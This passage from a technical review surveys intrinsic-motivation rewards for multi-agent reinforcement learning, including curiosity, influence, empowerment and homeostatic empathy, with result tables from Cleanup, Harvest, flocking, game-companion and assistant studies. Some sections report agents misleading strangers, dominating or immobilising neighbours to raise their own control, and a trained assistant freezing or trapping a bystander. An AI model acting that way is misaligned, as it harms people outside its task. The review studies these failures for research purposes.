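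As in the locked-box example, good and bad influence earn the same reward. The rewards would be the same if *j* went to the orchard when *k* stayed and kept away when *k* walked.

### Influence in Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in groups of five, in three versions:

- **Basic:** only some agents get the influence reward. They act first at each step, and the calculation reads the other agents' responses directly from their policies, which requires central control of training.
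- **Messages:** every agent sends a symbol to all the others at each step. The influence reward trains only the part of the agent that chooses symbols. A separate part chooses its other actions and learns only from the task reward.
- **Model of others:** each agent learns to predict what the others will do and estimates its influence from these predictions, so agents can train independently.

The table gives the collective return at the end of training. All three versions used the A3C learning method. The second row comes from earlier work in which agents lost reward if their earnings differed too much from the group's.

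| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C with no added reward | 89 | 485 |
| Aversion to unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence, messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, model of others | 392 | 588 |

Every version beat plain A3C in both games. Jaques and colleagues also compared each version with agents that had the same extra equipment but no influence reward. For the basic version, these agents could see what others did, and for the message version, they could send symbols but learned to choose them using only the task reward. The influence agents beat these agents too, so the gain did not come only from having more information. They also stayed ahead of both comparison groups when Jaques and colleagues multiplied collective return by equality.

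The size of the gain depended heavily on the version and the game. The version with a model of other agents gave the best result in Cleanup but did worse in Harvest than aversion to inequality. The other two versions showed the opposite pattern. These results come from the best settings that Jaques and colleagues found in a search, with five runs each. The best weight on influence ranged from 0.146 to 4.825, partly because the versions did not all measure divergence in the same way.

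To see how the influencers raised the total, Jaques and colleagues looked at recordings of successful groups, including a Cleanup group in which one agent had the influence reward. This agent moved only when it was going after an apple, so other agents could tell from its movements whether apples had appeared outside their own field of view. While the influencer stood still, an agent cleaning the river could tell that it was not yet worth going back to the orchard.

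This signal helped the others coordinate, but the influencer gave up very little to send it, because it was collecting apples for itself while another agent cleaned. The influence reward may have improved the group's total by making other agents' work more efficient, without making the influencer more willing to do that work.

There is stronger reason to expect influence to be helpful when it comes through messages. The listener chooses its actions to earn task reward, so it should learn to ignore a sender whose messages don't help it do so. Agents that were more influenced by messages tended to earn more task reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Influence rose above its average in fewer than 10% of steps, which suggests that listeners responded only when a message was useful.

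In Cleanup, the best message-senders put no weight on task reward when choosing symbols. A drive for influence was therefore enough to train useful communication, as long as the listeners had a task reward. Jaques and colleagues warn that this may depend on repeated contact. An agent that misleads others loses its influence if they meet repeatedly, but it might mislead a stranger without this loss.

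They also trained agents that valued other agents' rewards directly, at 0.85 times the value of their own. These agents reached high collective returns in both games, but in Cleanup they did not share the rewards evenly. Some never earned anything, and every group that scored more than 20 points had at least one agent that ended with zero or less.

### Curiosity and influence compared in the same games

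Schäfer tested curiosity and Jaques and colleagues tested influence, but they used different games and learning methods. In *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023) compared the two drives in Cleanup and Harvest. They trained groups of five agents with PPO, a widely used learning method that changes a policy in small steps, and searched for good settings for each kind of agent. One group had a curiosity reward based on prediction error, and in another every agent was rewarded for influencing the agents it could see.

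In Cleanup, agents curious about the world and agents driven to influence other agents earned about the same collective return, slightly more than agents with neither drive. Both did worse than groups whose members could see each other's rewards and had a built-in preference for how to balance those rewards against their own. The group whose members had strong but varied concern for others did best by a large margin.

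Groups that cleaned more waste earned more, with a correlation of 0.88. In the curious group, three agents mostly cleaned and two mostly ate. The best group divided the work the same way but did both jobs better. This is some of the most suggestive evidence that curious agents may take on costly work for a group. But Xiang and colleagues sorted agents into these roles by comparing them with the average, and they did not test whether the cleaners kept cleaning once the river was familiar.

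They also picked the point in training when each group scored best on test episodes. This came after 348,000 of a possible million steps for the curious group and after 726,000 for the influence group. The groups with built-in concern for others peaked even earlier, so the curious group's early peak could have causes other than curiosity helping briefly and then wearing off.

In Harvest, most of the groups did about equally well. Influence produced nothing like the improvement that Jaques and colleagues had found. One possible reason is the shorter training, since a million steps is very little for these games. In their basic experiment, Jaques and colleagues took at least 20 million steps just to raise the influence reward to its full weight.

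Xiang and colleagues tested no agent with both drives, so their study shows how the two compare but not whether they work better together.

### Heemskerk's test of the combination

The most direct test of the mix is a master's thesis, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Heemskerk (2020) combined curiosity with empowerment, hoping that agents would need less training to learn to cooperate. The experiments compared several kinds of agent, with and without intrinsic motivation, in Cleanup and Harvest.

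In the thesis, Heemskerk found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic motivation significantly changed the results under PPO. PPO also did not succeed in Harvest. Heemskerk limits both findings to PPO without hyperparameter tuning, that is, without a search for good values for settings such as the learning rate.

This result is evidence against a large effect that appears at all settings, but it doesn't show that the combination has no effect. The Harvest experiments provide little evidence either way, because the learning method was failing there. Tuning could also matter a great deal. The best weight on influence differed widely between the experiments of Jaques and colleagues, and a poor weight on curiosity can make an agent do worse than it would with no curiosity.

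The learning method may be another reason the results differ from the earlier success with influence, which used A3C. Heemskerk helped to develop a public version of the two games. *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, a copy of this code kept by the GitHub user timf34, likewise describes its PPO results as untuned and A3C as untested. But better tuning might not be enough to produce a large effect. Xiang and colleagues tuned PPO, and each drive alone still brought only a small improvement in Cleanup.

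### PIMAEX and the Consume/Explore environment

*PIMAEX* (Peer-Incentivized Multi-Agent Exploration; Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) connected the two drives more closely. Its reward encourages agents to influence one another in ways that make them more likely to reach new states. Agents exert this influence through messages, and each agent has a separate policy for choosing messages that learns only from the PIMAEX reward.

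The reward has three terms, with weights α, β and γ. The α term joins an agent's influence on others to its own curiosity. Joining two drives in one term can have a very different effect from adding them. Multiplication is one way to do it, and some invented numbers show the difference:

| What the agent does | Influence | Novelty | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directs others through a familiar routine | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
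| Explores alone | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Explores while directing others | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

An agent that maximises the sum goes off alone. With the product, it earns something only when influence and novelty occur together.

Kölle and colleagues tested their reward with four agents in an environment they call Consume/Explore. Agents can consume, which gives an immediate reward, or explore, which may lead to larger rewards later. The environment is deceptive because immediate rewards draw agents away from better long-term behaviour. Each agent also sees only part of the environment.

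The PIMAEX study compared the method with plain PPO and with PPO plus random network distillation. The results come from three training runs with different random seeds and from 600 evaluation episodes. Agents with the β term had the highest collective return, while agents with the α term explored most. A designer who wants a high collective return therefore cannot simply choose the reward that produces the most exploration.

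The large number of episodes gives a good picture of how the trained agents behaved, but three runs are few for judging a training method. If two equally good methods have three runs each, there is a 1 in 10 chance that all three runs of one will beat all three runs of the other.

### Whether curiosity and influence worked together

Kölle and colleagues tested the three terms only one at a time, so their results don't show whether an agent with several terms would combine the high return of β with the wide exploration of α, or whether the terms would interfere with each other.

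All the agents with an influence reward were also curious. An agent with influence but no curiosity is missing from the comparison, and without it we can't tell what the mix contributed. Suppose agents with neither drive score 10, curious agents score 12, and agents with both score 18. The missing agent could change the interpretation completely:

| Score with influence alone | What it would mean |
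|---|---|
| 18 | Influence explains the whole gain, and adding curiosity to it achieves nothing |
| 16 | Each drive helps separately, and their effects add up |
| 10 | Influence helps only when the agent is also curious |

Only the last row would show that the drives depend on each other. The middle row would also support the mix under the earlier test for the general hypothesis, because agents with both drives would outperform agents with the best single drive.

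The messages raise a similar problem. Kölle and colleagues describe the comparison agents only as PPO and PPO with curiosity, and don't state whether these agents could send messages. If they couldn't, the PIMAEX agents had an extra source of information as well as an extra reward. This could matter a great deal when each agent sees only part of the environment. Jaques and colleagues found that letting agents see each other's actions improved their results, even without an influence reward. A fair comparison would give every group the same message channel and change only the reward that trains the messages.

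It is also unclear whether the most successful agents were helping each other. The agents with the β term split into explorers and consumers, which resembles the split between cleaners and eaters in Cleanup. This division of labour can be efficient, but a group can earn a high total reward even when its explorers do the work and its consumers collect most of the reward.

Even if the explorers did earn less, they might not have been making a sacrifice. Curiosity rewards an agent for exploring, so an explorer may get more of its reward from novelty and less from consumption. As with the four agents at the river, a researcher could test this by checking whether the explorers keep exploring when no other agent benefits.

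## Empowerment for oneself and empowerment for others

Unlike an influence reward, ordinary empowerment doesn't reward an agent for changing what others do. Others matter mainly because their unpredictable actions reduce the agent's control over its own future.

### Other agents as noise

Imagine an agent that can set a lamp to on or off at each step, which gives it one bit of empowerment. A second agent then sometimes flips the lamp straight afterwards:

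| How often the second agent flips the lamp | First agent's empowerment |
|---|---|
| Never | 1 bit |
| 10% of the time | 0.53 bits |
| Half the time | 0 bits |
| Always | 1 bit |

In the last row, the first agent can choose the opposite of what it wants, so it keeps full control. Other agents' activity reduces an agent's empowerment only when it is unpredictable. A selfish agent therefore has a reason to make its neighbours predictable, and the easiest way may be to stop them from moving, as the power-seeking objection would lead us to expect.

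Calculating empowerment in a group is circular, because each agent's control depends on how much the others might do. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah and colleagues handle this with the interference channel, a model from telecommunications in which several senders each transmit to their own receiver and their signals interfere with one another. Here an agent's actions are its signal, its own future state is the receiver, and the other agents' actions are the interference.

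If each agent's action and future state are single numbers, agent *n*'s empowerment in bits is

Eₙ = ½ log₂( 1 + fₙₙ² Pₙ / (σ² + Σ fₙₘ² Pₘ) )

where the sum runs over all the other agents *m*. Pₙ is agent *n*'s power budget, which limits how widely its actions can vary. The number fₙₘ measures how strongly agent *m*'s actions move agent *n*'s future state, and σ² is the noise in the agent's sensor. (The full method replaces these numbers with matrices.) If every f and σ² equal 1, two agents get the following:

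| A's power | B's power | A's empowerment | B's empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 15 | 3 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 15 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

An agent gains a lot of empowerment by being stronger than its neighbour. But if both become five times stronger, each gains only 0.08 bits, because each also makes more noise for the other.

Real agents can usually act on their future in several ways, so they have to divide their power budget among them. The best division comes from a standard procedure called water-filling, named after pouring water over an uneven floor until the surface is level. For example, an agent with a budget of 4 and two ways of acting, with noise levels of 1 and 3, should put 3 units into the first and 1 into the second, so that power plus noise equals 4 for each. If another agent then raises the noise in the first from 1 to 5, the best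 division becomes 1 unit for the first and 3 for the second.

That change alters the noise the other agent faces, so the other agent must recalculate its own division. In iterative water-filling, the agents take turns doing this until nobody's division changes. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can increase its empowerment by changing only its own division. Under certain conditions, the agents reach the same equilibrium from any starting point.

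All of this concerns what the agents could do. To choose what they actually do, Shah and colleagues give them one of two policies:

- **Egoistic:** take the action that leads to the state where one's own empowerment is highest.
- **Altruistic:** take the action that leads to the state where one particular other agent's empowerment is highest.

Either way, the agent assumes the others do nothing on that step. It works from the system's equations of motion and doesn't learn anything. The altruistic policy differs from an influence reward because the agent increases what its partner can do, rather than its own power over the partner.

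### Two linked pendulums

In the smaller of their two experiments, Shah and colleagues joined the tips of two pendulums with an elastic tendon. Each agent could apply torque only at its own hinge and sense only its own angle. Being upright gives an agent high empowerment because a small push can send the pendulum either way. They varied how much torque each agent could apply and recorded which pendulums ended up within one radian (about 57 degrees) of upright.

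When both agents were egoistic and one was much stronger, the stronger agent usually reached the top and stayed there, holding the weaker one down through the tendon. When their strengths were similar, both could reach the top together. Neither agent reached the top with a torque below about 0.5.

The agents coordinated successfully without any concern for each other, since each was only trying to raise its own empowerment. Both had high empowerment when they stood upright together, but generally less than a dominant agent had with a much weaker partner. An egoistic agent therefore has no reason to prefer an equal partner, and the cooperation depends on neither agent being able to overpower the other.

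The researchers then made the right-hand agent altruistic towards the left-hand one, which remained egoistic. The left-hand agent reached the top over a much wider range of torques, including some at which it couldn't have righted itself under egoistic control. Giving the altruistic agent more torque widened this range further, because it used the extra strength to support its partner, whereas an egoistic agent had used it to dominate.

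The altruism came entirely from the designer, who chose both the policy and the agent to be helped. The result shows that a drive to empower others can produce help, as the coupling claim requires, but it is no evidence that a drive to empower oneself would turn into a drive to empower others.

### A flock that splits in two

The larger experiment used 125 agents moving at constant speed in two dimensions. They followed the Vicsek model, a standard simulation of flocking in which each agent tends to turn towards its neighbours' average direction. Shah and colleagues also let each agent steer and gave it a sensor that measured only its own heading.

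Without steering, the flock soon moved in a single direction. The order parameter, which is 0 when headings cancel out and 1 when they are all the same, approached 1. Average empowerment fell steadily because agents lose control over their own headings as they align with the flock.

With egoistic steering, the order parameter stayed near 0 and average empowerment stayed much higher. Starting from random headings, the agents still formed thin strands and then a band in which two streams moved in opposite directions. Nobody had programmed the streams, so they are a good example of how a selfish drive can organise a group.

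A slightly different drive can have the opposite effect. Shah and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Charlesworth and Turner, whose agents tried to keep as many different future views available as possible. Those agents stayed together and flew in the same direction. Both drives reward keeping options open, but Shah and colleagues' drive counts headings the agent can control, while Charlesworth and Turner's counts views it can reach. Claims about how "empowered" groups behave should therefore specify the agents' sensor.

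In a variation with 100 agents, one egoistic "leader" steered to increase its own empowerment, and the other 99 also steered to increase the leader's empowerment. The leader gained empowerment and moved against the rest of the flock, while the others lined up with each other and gave up their own freedom of direction. This is altruism in the sense that the helpers made a sacrifice for another agent, but 99 agents lost options for the benefit of one.

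### Trading one's own options against a partner's

The agents above were completely egoistic or completely altruistic. An agent that cares about both needs a rate of exchange. Suppose agent A is standing in a doorway that agent B wants to use, and count how many cells each could reach over the next few moves:

| | Cells A can reach | Cells B can reach | A's empowerment | B's empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
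| A stays | 5 | 2 | 2.32 bits | 1 bit |
| A steps aside | 4 | 8 | 2 bits | 3 bits |

Every move succeeds, so empowerment is again log₂ of the number of cells. Stepping aside costs A 0.32 bits and gives B 2 bits. If A maximises its own empowerment plus *w* times B's, it steps aside when

2w > 0.32

so *w* must exceed about 0.16. An agent that values B's options at a fifth of its own gives way, and a purely selfish one does not.

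Because of the logarithm, only proportional changes matter. Increasing B's cells from 20 to 80 would also be worth 2 bits, so A would make the same sacrifice for a partner that already had plenty of room.

A selfish agent may also step aside if doing so benefits it later. If stepping aside leaves A with 4 cells for one step but 6 from then on, because B is no longer in the way, A will do so without any concern for B when its discount factor is above about 0.55. To test for concern, a researcher would have to ensure that A gains nothing from B's departure.

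Adding curiosity can raise or lower the value of *w* above which A steps aside. If the cell beside the doorway is unfamiliar and worth a bonus of 0.4, A steps aside even with *w* = 0, but only until the bonus drops below 0.32. If the 0.4 bonus comes from something in the doorway instead, A moves only when *w* exceeds 0.36. Whether a mix of self-regarding drives makes A more considerate therefore depends on where the curiosity bonus is.

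### Coupled empowerment

In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, used such a weighted sum to control a companion character in a computer game. The companion takes the action with the highest expected value of

α_C E_C + α_T E_T + α_P E_P

E_C is the companion's own empowerment and E_P is the player's. E_T, transfer empowerment, measures how much the companion's actions can affect what the player later perceives, and is meant to keep the companion close enough to help. The weights, found by experiment, were 0.2 for E_C, 0.3 for E_T and 0.5 for E_P.

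With these weights, an agent in the doorway would readily step aside, since it values the player's options 2.5 times as much as its own. But the transfer term could make it stay, because from the doorway it can decide whether the player gets through. If a designer puts too much weight on transfer, the agent could end up controlling the player's movement instead of acting as a companion.

Guckelsberger and colleagues tried the rule in a simple dungeon with rooms, corridors and armed enemies, and described what happened in a few scenarios:

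- When an enemy threatened the player, the companion killed it, even if the companion itself was in no danger. It did so whatever the other two weights were, as long as the player's weight was above zero. At zero, the companion took no account of the player.
- The companion's own empowerment was low in a narrow corridor, so on its own account it would have stayed in the middle of the room. With a transfer weight of at least 0.3, it followed the player through.
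- It stood diagonally to the player where it could, which kept it close without blocking the player's way.
- When both were under attack, it saved itself first if the player would only be hurt. If the player was about to die, it sacrificed itself.

The last case is clearly prosocial. An agent driven only by its own empowerment would avoid death, but here the player's options outweighed the companion's. The companion's drive to keep its own options open was not enough to make it protect anyone. The weight given to the player's empowerment was important, which also supports the coupling claim.

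The rule alone didn't produce all of this behaviour. The companion looked only two moves ahead, so it ignored injuries that would not kill the player within that time. The researchers therefore made actions more likely to fail as a character's health fell, so that any injury lowered empowerment. The companion also sometimes kept away from the player, because the player might shoot it. They fixed this by leaving most player actions that would kill the companion out of its predictions. In effect, this built in an assumption that the player could be trusted, and they consider some such assumption necessary for supportive behaviour.

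The only evidence is descriptions of a few hand-made scenarios, with no success rates and no test with human players. The companion's reward has several terms, but they are all forms of empowerment, so the experiment shows how to balance one's own options against someone else's, not what curiosity would add.

The pet example that Christov-Moore and colleagues cite involves a similar balance. It comes from Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, whose agent maximises the discounted sum of

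α H(A | s) + β H(S′ | s, a)

The first part rewards varied actions and the second rewards varied results. The agent can press a lever to open or close a fence that confines a pet but not the agent. The pet's position is part of the state. With α = 1 and β = 0, the fence was open about half the time, because pressing the lever was just another way to vary the agent's actions. With β = 1, the agent left the fence open nearly all the time.

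Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, but the reward doesn't distinguish the pet's freedom from noise. The pet moves at random, so letting it out makes the next state harder to predict. In another test, a higher β also made agents more attracted to a room where every action had a random result, at least when they didn't look far ahead. Empowerment excludes such noise, so an ordinary empowerment drive would not have rewarded the agent for the pet's random steps.

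### Rewarding agents for reacting to each other

Transfer empowerment can also serve as a reward in learning. van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022), in *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation*, wanted to prevent a common problem in which agents that train together learn to expect particular actions from their partners and stop paying attention to what the partners really do. Their version measures how much agent *k*'s action can affect agent *j*'s next action:

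E(k→j) = max over ω of I(Aʲₜ₊₁ ; Aᵏₜ | sₜ)

Transfer empowerment takes the maximum over every policy ω that *k* might follow. This is its main difference from the influence reward, which uses *k*'s actual policy. In the orchard example, *k*'s average influence reward shrank once it walked most of the time. Its transfer empowerment would stay at 0.53 bits, because *j* would still react if *k* did something else. An agent can therefore settle into a good routine without losing the reward.

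They added this reward to the team's task reward in a speaker-and-listener game like the one Schäfer used. In the simple version the speaker has a symbol for each of three landmarks. In the challenging version there are six landmarks but only five symbols, so it does better to give directions. The hard version adds obstacles, and the listener can't see the landmarks. The table shows the listener's average distance from the target after training, and the rate at which it hit obstacles:

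| Agents | Simple | Challenging | Hard | Obstacle hits (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG alone | 0.221 | 0.440 | 0.520 | 0.603 |
| Influence reward | 0.716 | 0.949 | 1.076 | 0.220 |
| Transfer empowerment | 0.414 | 0.460 | 0.440 | 0.266 |

Transfer empowerment made the agents perform worse on the simple task, about the same on the challenging one and better on the hard one. Agents with the influence reward hit the fewest obstacles but also stayed farthest from the target, so they may have hit fewer obstacles only because they moved less. Each method had three training runs. The influence reward also used a different learning method from the other two, which makes that comparison less fair.

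An earlier paper, *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020), also tried joint empowerment, the control that all the agents' actions together have over the next state. In a large group, joint empowerment takes less computation than transfer empowerment because it doesn't consider every pair of agents. Belikov likewise describes a communicating group that optimises joint empowerment as a single organism.

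In one test, three agents had to reach three different landmarks without bumping into each other:

| Agents | Collisions | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG alone | 53.3% | 80.5% |
| Influence reward | 70.3% | 61.9% |
| Transfer empowerment | 43.3% | 89.9% |
| Joint empowerment | 13.3% | 95.9% |

Joint empowerment is low when agents are so close that they can hardly manoeuvre, so the agents learned to keep their distance. Using joint empowerment also reduced collisions between three simulated cars on a road with obstacles, from 31.9% to 12.4%. Some cars slowed down to let others go first.

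The agents in these tests shared a team reward, so they had no conflict of interest when one car gave way to another. The results are good evidence that empowerment can improve coordination, but testing for prosocial behaviour would require giving each car its own reward for arriving early.

Joint empowerment also does not depend on how control is divided between the agents. In the earlier example with four switches, the total is 4 bits whether the two agents share the switches equally or one takes them all. A group that maximised joint empowerment would therefore have no reason to prefer the equal division.

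### Agents that serve one partner

A designer can leave out the agent's own empowerment and reward it only for increasing its partner's options. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained helpers to increase the choices of a "leader" without giving the helpers the leader's goal. They measured choice by the number of states the leader could reach within a set number of steps, or by how varied its future states or next actions were likely to be.

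In one small grid, the helper could hold a door open by standing on a switch. It did so if it looked far enough ahead, and the leader reached its apple. In another grid, the leader's apple was at the end of a dead-end passage. A short-sighted helper blocked the entrance, because it was rewarded for giving the leader more choices and a leader in a dead end has fewer. The leader then couldn't reach the apple.

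The method also worked in a game of tag. Without helpers, trained opponents caught the leader 7.55 times per episode. Three helpers trained to increase the leader's choices reduced this to 2.87. Helpers trained on the leader's own reward reduced it only to 6.94, probably because that reward came only when the leader was caught, which gave them little to learn from. In this game, Franzmeyer and colleagues measured choice by how unpredictable the leader's next action was. This measure works only if the leader acts sensibly, because a leader that moved at random would appear to have the most choice.

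Both of these worlds had a single agent to help. Yang and colleagues added a bystander, who shares the space but whom the assistant has no instructions to help. They define bystander disempowerment as

D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

J is the bystander's empowerment summed over an episode, with later steps counting for less. If D is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. The experiments use an assistant that acts at random as the reference.

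They generated 400 layouts on a grid of 5 by 5 cells with walls and movable boxes, 100 for each of four levels of assistant capability. The user and the bystander each walked towards goals that reappeared elsewhere once reached. One kind of assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment. The other tried to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The table shows how often each disempowered the bystander:

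| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the objectives was small enough to be due to chance with the two weaker assistants, but far too large with the two stronger ones. More capability didn't always lead to more harm. The empowerment assistant harmed fewer bystanders once it could move any box, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without getting in anyone else's way.

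The ability to freeze the bystander for three steps had the most striking effect. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it. The other assistant had less to gain from freezing because its estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random. If this is right, a small modelling assumption accounts for much of the gap between 27% and 96%.

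Some of the harm was less direct. One assistant stayed on the bystander's goal. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it would never have helped the user. This counts as disempowerment because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have let the bystander out. The trained assistant would have done no harm in that case compared with one that did nothing, so the disempowerment rates depend partly on which assistant is used for comparison.

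Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's with equal weight. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander earned more reward, but the user earned less. (They credit the idea to van der Heiden and colleagues, whose joint empowerment is a different quantity, not a sum of individual ones.)

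In the main experiment, the assistant had a single drive aimed at one person, so the study is relevant to whose empowerment an agent should count but doesn't test a mix of drives. The user and the bystander also followed fixed rules, whereas real people might learn to avoid or resist an assistant that kept getting in their way.

### Whose options to count, and which ones

Simply adding up everyone's empowerment has the same weakness as joint empowerment, because it ignores how the total is divided. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a formula that gives more weight to people with less power:

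P = −log₂ Σₕ 2^(−ξ Iₕ)

Iₕ is the power of person *h*, and a larger ξ makes the formula more averse to inequality. If two people divide four switches between them and ξ is 1, the formula gives:

| Bits each person has | Sum | P |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 0.68 |
| 4 and 0 | 4 | −0.09 |

The formula also limits how far one person's gain can make up for another's loss. If two people start with 2 bits of power each and one falls to 1 bit, no increase in the other's power can bring P back to its starting value. An assistant with this objective would have a strong reason not to leave a bystander trapped in a corner.

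Heitzig and Potham also change what counts as power. Their Iₕ depends on how many possible goals a person could achieve, whereas ordinary empowerment counts every outcome the person can control, including ones nobody would care about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* proves that an assistant maximising empowerment can prefer to give someone a lot of control over irrelevant things. For example, it would rather offer a choice of 16 wallpapers (4 bits) than the ability to open or close the front door (1 bit).

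Unlike empowerment, counting goals requires a list of goals that people might have and a model of how they would pursue them. Heitzig and Potham leave the practical tests to a companion paper. Their robot also has no drive except to increase human power, so it never has to weigh people's options against its own.

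## Bodily needs combined with empathy

An agent that has to keep itself fed has its own needs to weigh against those of others. It also has a reason to stop eating once it is full, unlike an agent that earns a point for every apple. Researchers have used such agents to test whether seeing another agent's need is enough to make an agent help, or whether it must also treat that need as one of its own.

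### Needs with a set level

Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar near healthy levels. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned it into a reward for learning agents. The agent has internal variables h₁ to h_N, each with a set level hᵢ*. Its drive D measures how far all of them together are from those levels:

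D = ( Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

The reward for a step is the fall in drive, r = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁. Keramati and Gutkin choose exponents with n > m > 1, which makes large shortages count disproportionately. With n = 4 and m = 2, an agent that eats one unit of food gets the following rewards:

| Hunger | Thirst | Drive before eating | Drive after eating | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
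| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 4 | 18.4 | 16.5 | 1.9 |

Food is more rewarding to a hungrier agent, and eating when full is punishing because it pushes energy past the set level. In the last row, thirst lowers the value of food, and a unit of water would give a reward of 5.6, so the agent drinks first even though it has no priority rule.

Having several needs can also keep an agent moving. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), each place holds different amounts of several resources. An agent that stays where one resource is plentiful satisfies its need for that resource while its other needs grow.

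Over a long run, the discounted rewards add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising this total is equivalent to keeping future drive as low as possible, provided that the agent discounts the future. Without discounting, the total would depend only on the drive at the start and at the end, so an agent could starve for most of its life without reducing the total, as long as it ate at the end.

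A homeostatic agent in Harvest would stop picking apples once it was full. This might raise the group's total without any agent making a sacrifice, as with the agents that never learned to pick apples. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) builds multi-agent test environments around such limits. The environments illustrate failures such as maximising a homeostatic objective without limit and using up shared resources.

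Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, regard homeostatic drives and curiosity as complementary. An agent that has found water still has to look for food, and curiosity can help it search. The experiments on empathy below combined an agent's own needs with a partner's, but none of them gave agents a curiosity reward of that kind.

### Seeing a need and sharing it

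Cognitive empathy means knowing what state someone else is in, and affective empathy means sharing that state. Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* reports that the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio thinks cognitive empathy is not enough, and that an empathic AI would have to plan as if harm to others were happening to itself.

Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man tested the distinction in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*. They based their simplest task on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has unlimited food, while the other, the partner, has none and cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy drops to low with probability 0.1 per step, and low energy stays low until the agent gets food. At each step the possessor either eats, which sets its own energy to high,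 or passes food, which sets the partner's energy to high. An episode ends after 2,000 steps, or earlier if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps.

They compared four kinds of possessor:

| Condition | Sees the partner's energy | Partner's need counts in its drive |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | No |
| Affective | No | Yes, with weight 0.5 |
| Full | Yes | Yes, with weight 0.5 |

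In the last two conditions the possessor's drive is

D = D_possessor + w · D_partner

with w = 0.5. The drive for a single agent is −ln P*, where P* is a number for how desirable a state is: 0.95 for high energy and 0.05 for low. The drive is therefore about 0.05 at high energy and 3.00 at low energy.

Suppose the possessor has high energy and the partner has low energy. If the possessor eats, it is certain to stay high and the partner stays low, so nothing changes. If it passes the food, the partner recovers, but the possessor runs its usual 10% risk of dropping to low:

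| | w = 0 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Drive before acting | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| Reward for eating | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for passing if the possessor stays high | 0 | 1.47 |
| Reward for passing if the possessor drops to low | −2.94 | −1.47 |
| Average reward for passing | −0.29 | 1.18 |

The possessor eats the food when w = 0 and passes it when w = 0.5. On this step, any w above 0.1 is enough to make it pass the food, because a well-fed possessor gives up only its protection against a 10% risk. If both agents had low energy, the possessor would gain 2.94 by eating and half as much by passing, so it would feed itself first.

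The word "empathy" may suggest more than the formula contains. Since the reward is the fall in D, the affective agent receives its own homeostatic reward plus half of its partner's, but its energy sensor still measures only its own energy. It has an other-regarding reward, like the agent at the river whose reward counted others' points.

### Results in three environments

Yoshida and Man trained 20 possessors in each condition. Possessors with only their own needs rarely passed food, and their episodes did not get longer with training. Seeing the partner's energy made little difference. In the affective and full conditions, both agents stayed alive for long periods.

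The affective possessors could not tell when the partner was hungry, so they passed food very often and gave the partner more than it needed. The full possessors passed more often than the affective ones when the partner's energy was low. Seeing the partner's need made sharing more selective, but only in agents that already had a reason to share.

The second environment is a row of five positions, with the partner stuck at one end and food at the other. The possessor has to pick up food, carry it along the row and hand it over. Energy now falls by 0.003 per step, one item of food restores 0.1, and the drive is the square of the distance from the set level. In the third environment, both agents move around an open field. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 cannot move and depends on the other to bring it food. Accidents occasionally put an agent in this state.

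In both environments, affective agents learned to help, while agents without a shared drive did not, whether or not they could see their partner's energy, and their episodes stayed short. In the row, affective agents fed their partner at widely varying energy levels, so the partner's drive varied a lot.

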